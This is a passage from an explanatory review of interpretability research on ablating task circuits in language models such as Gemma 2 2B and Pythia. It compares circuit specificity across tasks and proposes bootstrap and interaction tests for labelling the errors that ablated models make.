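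They scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a component received its activation from a corrupted prompt. The specificity gap for task A compares its own circuit with the other five:

gap(A) = drop on A after ablating A's circuit − average drop on A after ablating another task's circuit

The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

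| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, it hardly mattered which task's circuit was ablated. The make-up of the circuits explains why. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and the circuits for name identification and Boolean logic are identical. A fallback that appeared in both of those tasks would therefore result from the same ablation. It would probably not be a fallback, since a model without most of its MLP blocks is likely to produce noise. A matched random control can't settle this for addition, because only about two MLP blocks remain outside that circuit.

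Li and Subramani recorded the top token from the whole vocabulary, so they had the information needed to label the errors, but the paper and its appendices don't list the wrong tokens. They report accuracy, the overlap between circuits and the comparison with random controls.

Neuron circuits are much more specific, though less so when they are larger. Selecting the top 30% of neurons on each prompt reduced the zero-ablation gaps to 18.1 and 14.8 points. But on a typical prompt, only about 4% of the most important neurons belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP blocks. In the name task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so there would be no errors to label. A follow-up on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that most name prompts shared left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top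 features instead lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the template, while those that identify the name vary from prompt to prompt.

The scoring method also complicates comparisons between tasks because it affects which components are included in a circuit. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A comparison between tasks should therefore use one method throughout, then be repeated in full with another.

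Li and Subramani's cross-task design also works for labels. The researcher ablates every task's circuit on every task and calculates a gap for each label:

label gap = share of A's errors with the label after ablating A's circuit − average share after ablating the other circuits

Suppose 70% of agreement errors match the nearest noun after the agreement circuit is ablated, and 68% do after the recall circuit is ablated (invented figures). The tendency to match the nearest noun then has little to do with the agreement circuit in particular. If the second figure were 40%, with a similar number of errors overall, the fallback would be much more specific to the agreement circuit.

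### Formal and functional tasks

Ablating connections instead of whole components may separate the tasks more clearly. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models, using 500 prompts per task. Five tasks, including subject-verb agreement, test formal competence, which means getting the form of language right. The other five, including name identification and factual recall, test functional competence, which means using language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation. The distinction comes from neuroscience, where some researchers argue that a separate network in the human brain handles language itself.

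They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and for mixed pairs. These medians are far below the 0.56 that Li and Subramani found for whole components. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but depend on different connections into and out of it.

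Still, every MLP block appeared in every circuit, and nearly all the connections shared by all ten tasks were between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone. Excluding it cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. A fallback study could therefore add two ablations, one that removes a task's circuit but keeps the backbone, and one that removes only the backbone. If removing only the backbone makes the model output common words in all three tasks, the frequency default is a sign of general damage.

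Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task by itself. On their scale, 0 is the model's performance on a corrupted prompt and 1 is its normal performance. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between formal and functional tasks it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. When they grouped the tasks by these scores, the formal tasks clustered together. Naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital formed a separate cluster.

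These are weak grounds for expecting the name and recall tasks to share a fallback that agreement lacks. The scores are low everywhere, and they measure what a circuit can do when the rest of the model is ablated, not what the rest does without the circuit. The circuits also differ in size because Hanna and colleagues took the smallest one for each task that recovered 85% of normal performance. These averaged 0.71% of the model's connections for agreement and 3.00% for a task about coloured objects, so ablating the two circuits would make a very unequal comparison.

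### Different circuits, same computation

It would be just as risky to conclude from a difference in circuits that two fallbacks have different causes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is mainly about this mistake, which it calls phantom specialization.

They used a copying task with random words. Each prompt lists five words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five. The model has to output the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, so word frequency varies while the task stays the same. A fifth condition samples words in proportion to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three independent samples per condition.

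Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this gap was statistically reliable in every model. But the differences had almost no effect on what the circuits could do. When the researchers added the connections found in only one band to those common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

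To check that their method could detect real specialization, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start tells the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The design is also a good template for labelling, because the wrong answer under each rule is the answer the other rule would give.

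Repeated extractions for the same frequency band often produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three extractions. So what remains of the model after an ablation depends partly on which extraction the researcher used, and the wrong tokens it outputs may too. Repeating the extraction several times and labelling the outputs each time would show whether the same fallback recurs.

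#### A below-chance result for agreement

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using prompts in which a noun between the subject and verb always had the opposite number from the subject. Connections specific to one band again transferred well, at 94% to 99%. More relevant here, the models preferred the right verb on at most 0.89% of prompts after the researchers ablated the circuits.

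That is far below chance, and it means the ablated models chose the verb that agrees with the nearest noun at least 99% of the time. At face value, this is the strongest evidence for a fallback in any of the three tasks.

The inserted values may well have caused it, though. The researchers replaced the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt. If that prompt had a subject of the opposite number, as in Hanna and colleagues' version of the task, the right verb for that prompt would also agree with the nearest noun. The output would then be a donor answer. In support of this reading, Yao and colleagues found that Pythia 1B still preferred the right verb on average after they mean-ablated a different agreement circuit.

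Prompts in which both nouns have the same number, such as "The key to the cabinet", would distinguish a donor effect from agreement with the nearest noun. With a donor about "keys", the first predicts "are" and the second predicts "is".

### Intervals and tests

The published studies don't compare labels across tasks, so the following statistical procedure is a proposal.

Sampling error alone can make a ranking of tasks unreliable. In the example at the start of this section, the corrected rates were 0.20 and 0.29. With 200 independent errors per task and known chance rates, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.24, so the data don't show which task has the higher rate. With 1,000 errors per task, it runs from about 0.02 to 0.15.

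Errors are rarely independent, however, because prompts from the same template share most of their words. If each template contributes m errors and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the n errors are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 errors from 15 templates, with ρ = 0.2, this is about 63. The margin of error for a share of 60% then grows from 5.5 points to about 12. Clusters like this occur in practice, as the failures on "the keys" in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit showed.

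A nested bootstrap accounts for the clusters by resampling templates before items:

1. Draw templates at random with replacement, as many as there are in the data.
2. Within each template drawn, draw prompts with replacement.
3. Draw the random control ablations with replacement as well.
4. Recalculate the share, the chance rate and the corrected rate for every label.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of each result as its interval.

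When resampling prompts, the researcher should keep each prompt's outputs from the intact model, the circuit ablation and the controls together. In the recall task, the same country appears in several wordings, so the researcher should resample countries as well as wordings. With only four or five templates, the confidence intervals will be too narrow, and writing more templates helps more than adding names to the old ones.

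The rate for every label, including "unresolved", needs an interval, because a reader who sees only the highest rate can't tell which other rates fell as it rose.

The number of control ablations also limits how small a p-value can be. If the circuit were no different from the random sets, it would be equally likely to have any rank among them. With 20 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing five labels in three tasks takes 15 comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction, a result must then have a p-value of 0.05/15 or lower to be significant, which requires at least 299 control sets.

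#### Testing the difference between tasks

Suppose nearest-token copying is significantly above chance in the name task but not in the agreement task. This doesn't show that the tasks differ, because the agreement result may just be less precise. The right test is of the interaction between task and label, meaning whether the label's excess over chance changes with the task:

I = f(task A) − f(task B)

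Here f is the corrected rate. The researcher calculates I in every bootstrap sample and checks whether its interval includes zero.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contains an example of the problem. In Pythia 410M, agreement circuits did better on their own frequency band than on others, by 1.9 points with values from corrupted prompts and by 0.2 points with zero ablation. Only the first effect was significant, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two methods (p = 0.22), so these results don't establish that the choice of ablation method matters.

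They also avoided treating related results as independent. Each sample of prompts produced three circuits, one for each matched band, so they shuffled the band labels only within a sample. Three samples with 6 possible orders each give 216 arrangements. A fallback study can test a circuit against a single control in the same way, by swapping the circuit and control labels within each template.

An interaction can also depend on the scale. A rise from 10% to 20% and one from 50% to 60% are equal in percentage points, but the first more than doubles the odds and the second multiplies them by 1.5. The researcher should choose the scale before looking at the results.

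### What to report for each task

The table below lists what a full comparison would report and how much of it the studies discussed so far provide. "Measured" means a study scored the outcome in an ablated model, sometimes only in a forced choice. "Inferred" means the outcome follows from average logits, probabilities, a few examples or a different kind of model. "Untested" means none of these studies provides a usable result. The measured values come from different models and ablation methods, so they should not be ranked.

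| Quantity after ablating the circuit | Name identification | Agreement | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer preserved | Measured: top token on 37.6% of prompts, down from 90.4% (Pythia 1B, Xu) | Measured in a forced choice: at most 0.89% (five Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) | Inferred: typical probability of the right capital falls from 24% to 9% (Pythia 2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues) |
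| Donor answer | Inferred: a donor with the names in the opposite order reverses the average preference | Inferred: may explain the 0.89% | Measured in a forced choice: donors lower accuracy on athletes' sports to 0% |
| Nearest-token copying | Inferred: on average, the two names end up about level | Measured in a forced choice: at least 99%, but the donor may be the cause | Untested |
| Positional choice | Untested | Untested | Untested |
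| Frequency default | Untested | Inferred: an LSTM defaults to the singular | Inferred: without the subject, the most common answer to the question should remain |
| Related but wrong | Untested | Untested | Inferred: small transformers often answer a different question about the same subject |
| Degradation | Inferred: ablating the copying heads in GPT-2 small changes predictions on other text less than a random ablation does | Inferred: the top tokens for two GPT-2 prompts stay the same | Untested |
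| Label shares after matched random ablations | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Label shares after ablating another task's circuit | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Label shares at several ablation strengths | Untested | Untested | Untested |
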